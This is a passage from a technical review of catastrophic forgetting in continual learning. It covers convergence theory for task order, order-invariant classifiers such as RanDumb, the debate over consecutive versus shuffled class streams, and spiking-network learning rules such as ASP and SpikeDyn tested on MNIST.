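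Work in 2026 showed that the penalty is unnecessary. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, prove the 1/k rate for the plain one-example update. ChatGPT Pro completed the proof after Gemini Deep Think had pointed to a link with functional analysis. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, obtain the same rate for forgetting in continual linear regression, and nearly the same rate for a much wider class of smooth error functions. Leaving out constants, reducing forgetting to 0.01 takes 100 million rounds at the 2025 rate and 100 at the new one.

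In this theory, shuffled training is a random order of tasks with one example each. Random order is not always best. *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (Yu and Diakonikolas, 2026) shows that a fixed cycle of single examples converges faster than random draws when the examples overlap only weakly. If none of them overlap, one cycle is enough. But Evron and colleagues constructed 128 overlapping one-example tasks on which random order clearly beat the cycle. The difference between the two orders matters less than the fact that both return to every example.

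The last row of the table is the most relevant to class streams, because each task appears only once. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues proved that random order alone, with no repeats, prevents catastrophic forgetting in a long enough sequence. They suggest that benchmarks with randomly ordered tasks may therefore hide some of the differences between methods. But for ten tasks, the part of their bound that does not depend on the number of weights is about 4, on a scale where an untrained model scores at most 0.5, and it only drops below 0.5 after about 38,000 tasks. Another part of the bound becomes useful sooner if the model has few weights, but the theorem guarantees very little for a ten-digit stream.

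In a small experiment in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network to copy a second network whose weights drifted slowly along a path, which they divided into tasks. Reversing the order of the tasks reversed the pattern of which parts of the path the network retained. Shuffling the tasks removed the link between a part's position on the path and how well the network retained it. Shuffling therefore spread the forgetting differently but did not prevent it.

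Averaging the weights also reduces the effect of order. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) gives bounds for the average of the weights over all rounds of 1/k for random order and T²/k for cycles. In the two-input example, averaging the weights after the block of A with those after the block of B gives (0.20, −0.18, 0.04), with outputs of 0.28 for A and −0.10 for B. Both outputs are far from their targets but have the right sign, because the shared weight's changes in the two blocks largely cancel.

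### What the linear theory leaves out

Most of these results assume that the model fits each task completely. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (Jung, Cho and Yun, 2025) instead studies training with a fixed number of gradient steps per task, using two classes and the logistic loss (the two-class version of the softmax loss). If one linear classifier can separate all the tasks, cyclic training finds the one with the widest margin, as training on all the data together would. Forgetting within a cycle falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of cycles. The learning rate must be small, and smaller still if each visit to a task has more steps, so the model can't move far during one visit.

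Assuming a joint solution also excludes tasks that conflict. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) drop this assumption and study a single pass over tasks that never return. Each task has its own best weights, and they measure forgetting by how much further the final weights lie from those of earlier tasks. When the error surface is shaped like a single bowl, more data per task erases the effect of earlier training. The part of their upper bound on forgetting that comes from differences between tasks then depends only on how far the last task's best weights are from the others. Consistent with this, less data per task went with higher final accuracy and better backward transfer in their experiments with small neural networks. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiment with rotated digits, extra passes over each task also made the consecutive result worse. But Cao and colleagues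 prove only upper bounds, which can't show that forgetting must reach those levels.

The largest gap is between linear models and deep networks. In a linear model, the weights that solve a task form a flat or at least convex region, and revisiting the tasks repeatedly leads to a point the regions share. Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* that for a broad class of deep networks these regions can curve, and training can then get stuck going back and forth. They give an example with four weights and two tasks in which forgetting stays catastrophic although a joint solution exists, and they guarantee convergence only if training starts close enough to a solution. Revisiting old tasks, which is sure to remedy forgetting in the linear theory, is therefore only likely to do so in a deep network. None of these results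 covers a ten-way softmax trained on one class at a time, where the pressure on absent classes adds to the problem.

### Learners that order cannot affect

Some classifiers avoid the problem because they add up what they see instead of correcting errors. The simplest is the nearest-class-mean classifier. It turns each image x into features φ(x) with a fixed function and keeps a running mean for each class:

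μ_c = (1/n_c) · Σ φ(x), over the n_c examples of class c

The classifier then assigns a new image to the class whose mean is closest. A sum is the same in any order, so the final means are identical for shuffled and consecutive streams. Images of sevens do not change the mean for zeros. In the two-input example, the classifier would store A and B as the means of their classes and get both right whichever came first. This works only while φ stays fixed, because if φ kept training, the old means would be averages of features it no longer produces.

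RanDumb, the method that Prabhu and colleagues introduce, builds on this idea without learning any features at all. It works in three stages:

1. It multiplies the pixels by random numbers drawn before training and takes sines and cosines of the results, which gives 25,000 features. Similar images get similar features.
2. It keeps a running mean for each class and one covariance matrix, a table of how the features vary together, for all classes. The matrix is also a sum, so order does not affect it.
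3. It assigns a test image to the nearest class mean, using the matrix to discount directions in which the features vary a lot anyway.

RanDumb sees each image once and stores none. Prabhu and colleagues compared it with published results for streams with one class per task. In the table, EWC is the weight-protecting penalty from the previous section, PEC is a method that classifies by prediction error, and miniImageNet has 100 classes of photographs.

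| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 10.1% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| EWC | 10.1% | 10.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Replay with 500 stored images | 84.4% | 40.6% | 12.5% | 5.7% |
| PEC | 92.3% | 58.9% | 26.5% | 14.9% |
| RanDumb | 98.3% | 55.6% | 28.6% | 17.7% |
| Network trained on all classes together, one pass | 98.3% | 74.2% | 33.0% | 25.3% |

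On MNIST, RanDumb's random features did as well as a network trained on all the digits together. A high score on consecutive MNIST therefore doesn't show that a network has learned features and kept them. CIFAR-10 leaves more room for improvement, since the jointly trained network scored almost 19 points higher than RanDumb.

RanDumb's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 28.6% whether the tasks have one, two, five or ten classes, as expected of a method that only computes sums. All three stages contribute to this accuracy. RanDumb scored 19.0% without the random features, 12.0% without the covariance matrix, and 10.4% without either.

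RanDumb's lead over other methods needs some qualification because it also trained on a mirrored copy of each photograph. Without the copies, its CIFAR-100 score was 26.9%, barely above PEC. It also uses a large covariance matrix, which has 625 million entries for 25,000 features, while the whole MNIST training set has about 47 million pixels. With 1,000 features, the matrix would have only a million entries, and accuracy on MNIST would still be close to 95%.

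Prabhu and colleagues then replaced the random features with those of a large image network already trained on ImageNet-21K, a huge photograph collection. They froze this network and trained only the simple classifier on top, with two classes in the first task and one in each later task. On bird species, the frozen features reached 88.5%, compared with 91.1% for joint training on all classes and 82.1% for SLCA, a method that continues to train the large network slowly. The gap between the frozen features and SLCA was much larger on car models, at 67.1% to 18.2%.

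Most prompt-tuning methods did far worse and collapsed in this test. These methods keep the large network frozen and learn small additional inputs, called prompts, that steer it towards the new classes. Prabhu and colleagues suspect that a prompt learned for 20 or 50 classes picks out differences that also help with later classes, while a prompt learned for one or two does not. They did not test this directly. The collapse shows that a method can score well when many classes arrive together and still fail when they arrive one at a time, even when the underlying features are excellent.

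A test that starts from good features therefore needs a frozen baseline. If a fixed network with class means scores nearly as well as the method under test, most of the result comes from features the network learned earlier, in ordinary training with all the data available. On the car models, joint training reached 86.9%, almost 20 points above the frozen features. The network had something new to learn about those images, and their order matters again.

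## Three views on which stream is the right test

The consecutive protocol reveals forgetting that shuffling hides, but researchers disagree about whether a stream in which no class returns is a sensible test. Some argue that it is. Others would let old classes return or keep old data available, and limit computation instead. A third group thinks no single stream can show how well a method retains what it learns.

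### Classes should arrive once and never return

The argument for the strict rule begins with small devices. Panda and colleagues consider smartphones and networked sensors, which have little memory or power and must learn from raw data as it arrives. Putra and Shafique add robots and drones in unknown terrain. Such devices have to keep learning while in use, from data that nobody labels or puts in order. A drone may film forest for an hour before it reaches the first road, and then have to learn about roads without forgetting what it learned about forest.

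To shuffle its data, the drone would need to store old examples, and Panda and colleagues doubt such a device could do this. It would also have to retrain on all of them whenever something new appeared, which takes time and energy. The smaller of Putra and Shafique's two networks took 35 hours to train on MNIST on a Jetson Nano, a small computer board that draws 10 watts. If training time is proportional to the number of images, retraining on all the digits so far after each new digit would take about eight days in total.

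Even critics of the strict rule accept this argument for small devices. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning: Applications and the Road Forward*, note that reading and writing memory can use up to 99% of the energy on the smallest devices. They also mention a robot vacuum cleaner that sent images from inside people's homes to the manufacturer for labelling. A robot that could learn locally would not have to send them.

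The rule also makes a score easy to interpret. If zeros never return, any accuracy on zeros at the end of the stream must have survived training on the nine other digits. If a few zeros do return, the final accuracy may also reflect relearning. The condition is therefore usable as a test even though Putra and Shafique describe it as extreme. In their experiments, methods with comparable accuracy on shuffled digits differed in accuracy on consecutive ones.

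A third argument is that loose rules make some methods look better than they are. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, found that the usual tests favoured weight-protecting methods such as EWC. No method of this type had succeeded under all five requirements they proposed. Fixed class splits are also easy to build and reproduce. Korte and colleagues want researchers to report much more than a benchmark's name, but they credit such synthetic tests with much of what is reliably known about forgetting.

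Supporters of the strict rule need not expect perfect retention. Panda and colleagues hold that a network of fixed size has to forget something to learn, as they believe the brain does. They want it to forget unimportant material gradually while keeping what matters, and a consecutive stream shows whether it can.

### Old classes return, and old data are cheap to keep

Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues (2021), in *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?*, call the rule the "no repetition" constraint and argue that it makes forgetting artificially severe. A robot that handles objects will handle the same kinds again, and situations also recur in driving and financial markets. How often a pattern returns also helps a learner decide what to keep, since there may be no point in recognising one that never recurs. The consecutive protocol removes this clue but still penalises the network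 equally for forgetting any class.

Cossu and colleagues worry that such severe forgetting draws researchers' attention away from other goals, such as using old knowledge to learn new things faster. It may also have led researchers to overestimate the value of replay, because stored examples add less when old classes recur naturally in the environment.

Their alternative works with any labelled dataset. The experimenter decides which classes appear in which tasks, then divides each class's images evenly among its tasks. A class with 100 images that appears in four tasks contributes 25 different images to each. This is not replay, because no image repeats and the network stores no past data.

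Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions About Catastrophic Forgetting*, treat recurrence as a matter of degree. If each task contains C classes drawn at random from a total of N, a given class appears in a fraction C/N of the tasks, or once every N/C tasks on average. With ten classes and two per task, each class returns every five tasks on average. A class returns in almost every batch of a shuffled stream but never returns in a consecutive one. Lesort and colleagues want to study the range in between, where they would place factory robots and news feeds. They argue that short sequences of separate tasks cannot reveal knowledge that builds up slowly over many returns.

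The objection about storage rests on prices. Verwimp and colleagues examined 77 papers on continual learning from four major conferences in 2022 and 2023. All but three restricted how many examples a method could store, and more than half never mentioned the cost of computation. Verwimp and colleagues then considered five uses for continual learning:

- correcting a model's mistakes
- adapting a model to a person or a specialism
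- learning on a small device
- updating a model without retraining it from scratch
- reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions

Computation matters in all five, but only the small device has a built-in memory limit. They cite an estimate that storing ImageNet's standard training set costs 66 cents a month and training a model on it once costs $500. The price of one training run would pay for 63 years of storage. They also don't think privacy justifies a tiny memory, since training data can sometimes be recovered from the finished model.

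Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, built a test on this reasoning. They have in mind platforms such as Instagram, where new images arrive while a model trains and delays leave hate speech unchecked. A method may store every image it receives, but at each step, when new data arrive, it gets only a fixed number of training iterations. One budget allows 400 iterations of 1,500 images per step, or 600,000 images. By the fifth step 1.5 million images are in storage, so the method can train on at most 40% of them. They apply such budgets to shuffled, time-ordered and class-ordered streams, which makes consecutive classes one condition among several.

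In *The CLEAR Benchmark*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) focus on gradual change. They sorted Flickr photographs from 2004 to 2014 by upload date and labelled the same eleven categories in each period. What belongs in a category changes over time, so "camera", for instance, comes to include smartphones. The researchers consider abrupt splits unnatural and possibly harder than necessary, because what a network has learned from one task may be of little use in the next. They also propose testing a model on the period after the one it last trained on, since a deployed model always faces newer data than it has seen. A network could do well on that test while getting worse at photographs from 2004.

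Cossu and colleagues expect the consecutive test to remain useful for quick experiments, and object only to relying on it so heavily.

### No single stream is the right one

Korte and colleagues write the result of an experiment as a function of four things:

outcome = f(stream, cut, access; learner)

On this view, the claim that method A beats method B is incomplete until the experimenter has described how the stream was divided into tasks, what the learner could use (such as stored examples or task labels), and the learner itself. The learner is the network in its current state, which depends on what it has already trained on and in what order. Two copies of a network that receive the same tasks in different orders are therefore different learners by the time of the test.

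How a stream is divided into tasks can greatly change the forgetting score, even when the training stays the same. Suppose a network sees the ten digits one after another and always predicts the digit it was trained on most recently. If each digit counts as a task, accuracy on every earlier task falls from 1 to 0, so the forgetting score is 1. If each pair of digits counts as a task instead, with the same training, the network gets only the ones right after seeing the zeros and then the ones. Its accuracy on the first task therefore starts at 0.5 before falling to 0, and the forgetting score is 0.5. The final average accuracy is 0.1 in both cases because the network is the same.

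Benchmark names can hide such differences. Korte and colleagues point out that researchers have run Split CIFAR-100 with anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task, often choosing new groups of classes for each run. They also found "task" used for both telling two digits apart and an entire dataset for teaching a language model to follow instructions.

A change of class seems a natural place to divide a stream of digits, but a continuous recording has no such obvious boundaries. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) use 40 weeks of internet traffic, which could be divided into weeks or months with equal justification. They consider this choice part of the test because their results changed with task length even though the stream, model and training budget stayed the same. Researchers usually treat it as data preparation.

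Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, go further and question whether every problem has tasks or classes to divide. Four of them also co-wrote the paper by Verwimp and colleagues. They accept that there are good reasons for the popularity of separate classes, which are simple, transparent and reproducible, but they doubt that methods designed for such streams will work elsewhere. One common way of coding facial expressions records whether each of 12 muscle regions is active, which allows 4,096 combinations. With 32 regions there would be over four billion, and presenting the combinations one class at a time would make little sense.

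Mitchell and colleagues' other example is a robot that pushes boxes whose contents it can't see. It has to work out where the weight lies from how each box moves. The centre of mass can be anywhere within a continuous range, so there are no hidden task boundaries to find. If the mix of boxes shifts, a robot that preserves all its old behaviour can't improve on boxes it previously handled badly, so they consider some forgetting desirable.

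They recommend separating a dataset from its schedule, the order in which the learner receives it. Researchers should first decide which reorderings carry no information, and then look for methods that give the same results under those reorderings. Sorting MNIST by digit adds no information about what a seven looks like, so ideally it would not affect the network. Sorting photographs by date does carry information, because it shows how cameras have changed. RanDumb already meets this standard on digits, since it only computes sums, which do not depend on order. Korte and colleagues see the proposal as complementary to their own, because researchers have to describe a stream before they can say which reorderings are uninformative. *CLEVA-Compass* (2021), an earlier attempt at fuller reporting, offered a compact diagram of the conditions behind a result.

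### Where they agree and where they part

All three positions imply that accuracy on a shuffled stream, taken alone, says nothing about retention. For Panda and colleagues, shuffling keeps supplying the old material. On Lesort and colleagues' scale, it is the end where a class hardly has time to be forgotten. In Korte and colleagues' terms, it is a different stream, and its result does not transfer to others without further evidence. There is also wide agreement that a learner should be able to let some things go. The disagreements that experiments can address are narrower:

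1. Does order change the ranking of methods? The case for a consecutive test is much weaker if the best method on shuffled data is also the best on consecutive data. Putra and Shafique's results suggest that it need not be. But a limit on computation may change the ranking again. Under theirs, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues found that no established method beat simple random sampling from everything stored.

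2. Does forgetting stay severe once classes or stored examples return? Cossu and colleagues expect even natural repetition to soften it. A supporter of the strict rule could grant this and still reply that a drone can't count on seeing the forest again. Experiments can show how much recurrence is enough, but whether a device will get that much depends on where it is used.

3. Does the division into tasks drive the result? In the digit example, it changed the forgetting score but not the network. Some methods also act on the boundaries. EWC, for instance, works out which weights to protect at the end of each task, so moving a boundary changes the training itself. Filat and colleagues think the effect is large enough to alter conclusions, whereas most other researchers take the division as given.

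4. Does any of this carry over to large pretrained models? The argument from small devices concerns small networks that learn from scratch. Verwimp and colleagues suggest that forgetting may be milder in a large model, because a new task requires only a small adjustment compared with the original training, but they leave the question open. Korte and colleagues point to a difficulty in testing it. Developers seldom publish the data behind such a model, so an outside experimenter often can't tell whether a "new" task is really new to it or an old one coming back.

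## Spiking networks tested under both protocols

The researchers who named the dynamic and non-dynamic environments also tested learning rules in both, so their papers provide direct evidence on whether class order changes which method looks best. Most of this early work used the same kind of network, which learns to recognise handwritten digits without labels.

### A layer of digit templates

A spiking neuron has a voltage that rises when pulses, called spikes, arrive and leaks away in between. In the simple version that Panda and colleagues use, the voltage V follows

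τ · dV/dt = −V + I

where I is the current from arriving spikes and τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike of its own and its voltage resets. The weight of a connection determines how much current each arriving spike delivers.

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) changes the weight of a connection between two neurons according to when each one fires. If the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, it may have helped to cause that spike, so the connection grows stronger. If it fires just after, the connection weakens. The change is largest when the two spikes are close together in time. STDP requires no error signal or label and uses only information from the two connected neurons.

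In *Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, Diehl and Cook (2015) built the network that later papers adapted. It has 784 input neurons, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, and neurons for brighter pixels fire more often. Each image is shown for 350 milliseconds. Every input neuron connects to every neuron in an excitatory layer, where the learning happens. When an excitatory neuron fires, it triggers a partner neuron that inhibits all the other excitatory neurons. As a result, only a few excitatory neurons respond and adapt to any one image.

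In the main version of the rule, a neuron that fires changes each of its input weights by

Δw = η · (x − x_target) · (w_max − w)^μ

Here η is the learning rate, and x is a trace of the input's recent spikes, which goes up by 1 with each spike and then fades. The exponent μ controls how much the change depends on the current weight. A bright pixel has a high trace, so its weight rises towards the maximum, w_max. A dark pixel's trace is below the target, so its weight falls. After many images, a neuron's 784 weights look like a digit when laid out as a square. Diehl and Cook compare this to k-means clustering, in which each cluster centre moves towards the examples nearest to it.

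A few neurons could still win most of the competitions. To prevent this, Diehl and Cook use a balancing mechanism called homeostasis, which raises a neuron's threshold slightly each time it fires and lets the increase, θ, decay slowly. Neurons that fire often then need more input to fire, so others can win.

The network trains without labels. The experimenter then turns learning off, shows the training set once more, and uses the labels to assign each neuron to the digit it responds to most strongly. The network classifies a test image as the digit whose neurons fire most on average. With shuffled training, Diehl and Cook's networks reached 82.9% accuracy with 100 excitatory neurons, 87.0% with 400, 91.9% with 1,600 and 95.0% with 6,400. The larger networks also trained longer, for up to 15 passes through the data.

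In a consecutive run, the weights stop adapting to zeros once the zeros have passed, but the experimenter still needs labelled zeros at the end to find out which neurons respond to them. Allred and Roy (2020), in *Controlled Forgetting*, measured how much accuracy this labelling step can produce by itself. They labelled the neurons of untrained networks with random weights, and the networks with 6,400 neurons scored 53.30%. An accuracy of around 50% on consecutive digits may therefore mean that training preserved nothing useful.

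### Why separate templates still get overwritten

A neuron in this network keeps its template while it stays silent, so forgetting depends on which neurons respond to a new digit. Allred and Roy compared networks with and without homeostasis on consecutive digits and found that both forgot, but in different ways.

Without homeostasis, the first few neurons to learn a digit kept winning because their templates were closer to any new digit than the random weights of unused neurons were. The network therefore overwrote those templates for each digit in turn. With 6,400 neurons, the final accuracy was 32.97%, and the network classified no fives, sevens or eights correctly.

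With homeostasis, rising thresholds spread activity over the whole layer, including neurons that held older digits. This made better use of the network, and accuracy reached 61.95%, but each new digit damaged templates throughout the layer. Allred and Roy point out that this kind of balancing assumes a random mix of inputs. In a shuffled stream, a neuron that fires unusually often is probably responding to more than its share of inputs. But during a run of sevens, the neurons that recognise sevens ought to fire often, and raising their thresholds pushes the sevens onto neurons that hold other digits.

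### ASP: weights that leak unless the neuron is busy

Panda and colleagues designed adaptive synaptic plasticity (ASP), which lets weights fade to make room for new digits. Its updates have two phases.

The recovery phase is a modified form of STDP. When an excitatory neuron fires, each of its input weights changes by

Δw = η(t) · [(Pre_rec − offset) − k / 2^Pre_acc]

η(t) = k₁ / (Post + 1)

where k and k₁ are constants. Pre_rec depends on the input's most recent spike. It jumps to 1 when the input fires and fades with a time constant of 4 milliseconds. With the offset at 0.2 and the last term left out, the weight rises if the input fired within about the last 6.4 milliseconds and falls otherwise. Pre_acc counts the input's recent spikes over a longer period, so inputs that fire often gain more. Post counts the receiving neuron's own recent spikes. A neuron whose Post stands at 3 learns at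 a quarter of the full rate, which makes it harder for a new image to overwrite a template that is already responding well.

In the decay phase, every weight leaks towards zero, whether or not any neuron fires:

τ_leak · dw/dt = −α · w

τ_leak = k₂ · (Post + 1) · 2^(v_thresh + θ)

The constants α and k₂ set the overall speed, and v_thresh + θ is the neuron's current threshold. Each extra unit of threshold doubles the time a weight takes to fade, so a neuron's weights fade eight times more slowly once its threshold has risen by three units. Since θ goes up whenever the neuron fires, the network retains frequently seen digits longest. *A survey and perspective on neuromorphic continual learning systems* likens this to weight regularisation, the family of methods that includes EWC, except that neuron activity determines which weights to protect.

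Decay alone would not be enough. When Panda and colleagues trained nine neurons with a rule that included decay but ignored the receiving neuron's spikes, all nine learned the same pattern. While learning a 4, they showed traces of the 0 they had learned before it, but none of the 5 before that. Adding STDP made the neurons compete and learn different digits.

The main experiments used 6,400 excitatory neurons, trained with either STDP or ASP. Panda and colleagues also tried a linear leak, in which weights fade at a rate that does not depend on their size.

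| Learning rule | Shuffled digits | Consecutive digits |
|---|---|---|
| STDP | 94.3% | 23.3% |
| ASP, exponential leak | 96.8% | 94.85% |
| ASP, linear leak | 95.6% | 94.2% |

ASP outperforms STDP by 2.5 points when the digits are shuffled and by more than 71 points when they are consecutive. The shuffled results alone might make ASP look like a minor improvement.

### The extra images of early digits

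In the consecutive run, Panda and colleagues gave the network more images of the early digits so that it would not completely forget them. Putra and Shafique object to this imbalance. A smaller test suggests why Panda and colleagues thought the extra images were necessary. When a network of nine neurons trained with ASP learned 2, then 1, then 0, it replaced its templates for 2 with templates for 0 and kept those for 1.

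The schedule may have suited ASP better than STDP, although both trained on the same number of images. More images of a digit mean more firing, higher thresholds and a slower leak, so the schedule strengthened the signals ASP uses to determine which weights to keep. STDP has no such mechanism. ASP's 94.85% therefore reflects its performance when the oldest digits get the most training. Panda and colleagues do not report a 6,400-neuron run with equal numbers of images per digit.

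Such a schedule would be very hard to arrange for a device in the field. Allred and Roy note that the device would need information about when the task changes. Allred also co-wrote the ASP paper.

Another experiment by Panda and colleagues avoids most of this problem. They trained a network of 100 neurons with STDP on shuffled digits from 0 to 8, so none of these digits had the advantage of coming first with extra images. They then continued training on nines alone, using STDP in one case and ASP in the other. Accuracy was 62.8% with STDP and 73.4% with ASP, a gap of about 11 points instead of 71. The smaller gap can't be attributed to the schedule alone, because this test was also milder, with one change of task instead of nine and a much smaller network.

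### SpikeDyn: the same number of images for every digit

To save energy in SpikeDyn, Putra and Shafique removed the inhibitory neurons and let the excitatory neurons inhibit one another directly. They also changed the learning rule in four ways:

1. The learning rates depend on recent activity. A factor for strengthening weights equals the highest spike count of any excitatory neuron divided by a set number of spikes, rounded up. A factor for weakening them equals the same count divided by the highest count of any input.

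2. Weights decay according to τ_decay · dw/dt = −w_decay · w, where w_decay is inversely proportional to the number of excitatory neurons. A network of 200 neurons therefore forgets twice as fast as one of 400, because it has less room. Unlike in ASP, this rate doesn't depend on how busy a neuron has been.

3. The threshold increase θ is proportional to its own decay rate and to the time each image is shown. If θ is too high, neurons that have learned early digits won't respond to later ones, and the network struggles to learn. If it is too low, they respond to everything and lose what they had.

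4. Updates happen at set intervals instead of at every spike. If any excitatory neuron has fired during the interval, only the most active one has its weights strengthened. If none has fired, weights are weakened. This prevents many changes caused by chance spikes or by features that several digits share.

Putra and Shafique compared SpikeDyn with ASP and with the Diehl and Cook network, using equal numbers of images per digit. The table gives SpikeDyn's accuracy gains over ASP.

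| Test | 200 neurons | 400 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Newest digit, consecutive | 23% on average, up to 38% | 21% on average, up to 29% |
| Earlier digits, consecutive | 4% on average, up to 36% | 8% on average, up to 37% |
| All digits, shuffled | Comparable | Comparable |

SpikeDyn's advantage on consecutive digits came mostly from learning the newest digit better. Putra and Shafique describe it as comparable to ASP on earlier digits. So the consecutive order revealed a difference in plasticity more than in forgetting.

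The Diehl and Cook network also learned new digits poorly from digit 2 onwards, because zeros and ones already occupied most of its connections, and new patterns mixed with the old ones. A low final score for STDP therefore reflects both forgotten old digits and poorly learned new ones.

### How fours became nines

By the end of the consecutive run, SpikeDyn's 400-neuron network did badly on fours, often classifying them as nines. Putra and Shafique attribute this to the strokes the two digits share and their positions in the sequence. A neuron with a template for 4 responds to many nines, and each time it fires, its template moves a little closer to a 9. By the end, some neurons that had recognised fours recognised nines instead. No later digit overwrote the nines because they came last.

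Fours and nines are also easy to confuse when the training order is random. The most common error of Diehl and Cook's 6,400-neuron network, trained on shuffled data, was classifying a 4 as a 9, which happened with 57 of the 982 test fours. Attributing the confusion to class order therefore requires showing that the order made it worse.

Allred and Roy's results help separate forgetting caused by weight changes from accuracy lost because the test includes more classes. After nines were added, accuracy on fours fell by 23.07 points in the STDP network with homeostasis and by 10.98 points in the network with random weights, which had learned nothing that could be overwritten. The second drop came from the test itself. Once nines are among the possible answers, some neurons labeled 4 are relabeled 9, and some fours that were classified correctly no longer are. The two networks differ too much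 to simply subtract one drop from the other, but weight changes probably don't explain all of the apparent forgetting of fours.

### Does order change the ranking?

Within each paper, the researchers compared methods on the same stream with networks of the same size, so their main finding stands: differences between methods that are small or absent under shuffling can be large on consecutive digits. Comparisons between the papers are much less reliable.

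| | ASP's main experiment | SpikeDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons | 6,400 | 200 and 400 |
| Images per digit, consecutive | More for earlier digits | Equal |
| Simulation software | BRIAN | BindsNET |
| Consecutive result | Average over all digits | Newest and earlier digits separately |

An average for SpikeDyn's learning rule appeared a year later in *lpSpikeCon* (Putra and Shafique, 2022), which used the rule as a baseline on consecutive digits. It scored 62% with 200 neurons and 66% with 400. SpikeDyn did better than ASP when Putra and Shafique tested the two under the same conditions, even though its 66% here is almost 30 points below ASP's 94.85%.

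Network size explains some of this. In Diehl and Cook's shuffled tests, accuracy was 8 points higher with 6,400 neurons than with 400. Longer training also hurt smaller networks more in Allred and Roy's own method. Raising the number of passes through each digit from one to 20 cut training accuracy from about 87% to 75% with 400 neurons, but hardly changed it with 6,400. The rest of the difference could come from the image counts, the learning rules or the software. *BindsNET*, for instance, includes a slightly simplified version of the Diehl and Cook network.

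Allred and Roy's Controlled Forgetting Network gives a cleaner comparison of the two orders. It adds a neuron that fires only when the rest of the layer stays silent, which usually means the image is unfamiliar. This neuron then stimulates the others, favouring those that have fired least, and briefly sets their learning rate to 1. The first to respond copies the new image in a single step, while the others keep their templates. The network uses no homeostasis, and no digit gets extra images to protect it.

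With 6,400 neurons, this network scored 95.24% on consecutive digits, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. This is slightly above the 95.0% that Diehl and Cook's network reached on shuffled digits, and 33 points above STDP with homeostasis on consecutive digits. Across seven network sizes, the consecutive order reduced accuracy by only 1.04% on average. Of all the digits added, the nines lowered overall accuracy the most, by 1.06 points.

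In the ASP paper, the same method won under both orders, but by different margins. SpikeDyn roughly tied under one order and led clearly under the other. Neither result is a reversal, in which the method that wins on shuffled data loses on consecutive data.

*lpSpikeCon* compares two networks whose ranking reverses between the protocols. Putra and Shafique wanted to save memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. With 400 neurons and 4-bit weights, a network using SpikeDyn's rule scored 20% or less on each of the digits 6, 7, 8 and 9 after consecutive training. They then lowered its firing threshold and made its weights decay faster. The adjusted network scored above 20% on every digit and averaged 67%. The original would have needed more than 98% on the other six digits to match that average. On shuffled digits, the original scored 77% and the adjusted network 71%. The changes that helped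 with later digits in consecutive training seem to have reduced accuracy when the digits were shuffled.

This reversal warrants caution because Putra and Shafique chose the adjusted settings by trying many combinations and testing each on the consecutive sequence, which favours the adjusted network there. With 6-bit weights, the adjusted network also led on shuffled digits, by 78% to 75%. A reversal can happen, but these papers give little reason to think it is common. In all of them, the winning method was the researchers' own, and they designed it for consecutive digits. The large gaps therefore show what such a design can gain over a rule meant for mixed data, not how much two independently chosen methods would typically differ.

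### Why MNIST is a weak test of retention

MNIST suits this kind of network unusually well because its images already fall into tight clusters, so a single layer of templates can separate most of them. Diehl and Cook expected the accuracy of their design to level off at around 95–97% as neurons were added, which is about as accurate as comparing each image with the most similar stored examples. Deeper networks trained with STDP do better. *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey and benchmark of local learning rules for spiking networks, lists one at 98.4%.

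A single layer also avoids much of the difficulty that deep networks face, because each neuron holds its own template and no later layer depends on it. In a deep network, a change to an early feature can disturb everything built on that feature. Allred and Roy suggest, but don't test, that a deeper system might need to keep learning only in its last layer or two, above features that stay fixed. A method that protects templates on MNIST may therefore help little where the features themselves have to change.

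### What newer studies test

ASP and SpikeDyn are early examples of this research. Newer studies mostly train deeper spiking networks with labels, often by a form of backpropagation, and follow the benchmarks used for ordinary networks. They also test on harder images.

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Efficient Continual Learning with Dynamic Structure Development of Spiking Neural Networks*, tested a spiking network on CIFAR-100 with and without task labels. The network assigns unused neurons to each new task, removes those that contribute little, and freezes the rest. With ten classes per task, it scored 77.92% when given the task label and 60.47% when it had to choose among all the classes. iCaRL, a replay method for ordinary networks, scored 84.20% with the label and 51.40% without it. The ranking reversed because the label was removed, not because of the class order, which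 was consecutive in both tests.

Han and colleagues trained a separate classifier to identify the task when it isn't given, replaying 2,000 samples for each task. Storing that many from every task would take up 40% of the training images with ten classes per task, and 80% with five. The main network freezes its old neurons to protect them, but its class-incremental score also depends on data from earlier tasks.

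The 2026 papers differ on whether to store old examples for replay. *STAER* (2026) uses replay to train a deep spiking network on consecutive groups of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and reports accuracy comparable to that of strong non-spiking networks. *Energy-Aware Spike Budgeting for Continual Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) also uses replay, mixing old examples from a fixed-size, class-balanced store into each batch. *Gradient-Free Continual Learning in Spiking Neural Networks via Inter-Spike Interval Regularization* (2026) rules out replay because brain-inspired chips have limited memory. Its tests include Split MNIST, MNIST with the pixels rearranged differently for each task, and digits recorded by a camera that registers changes in brightness. It reports average accuracy, backward transfer and forgetting.

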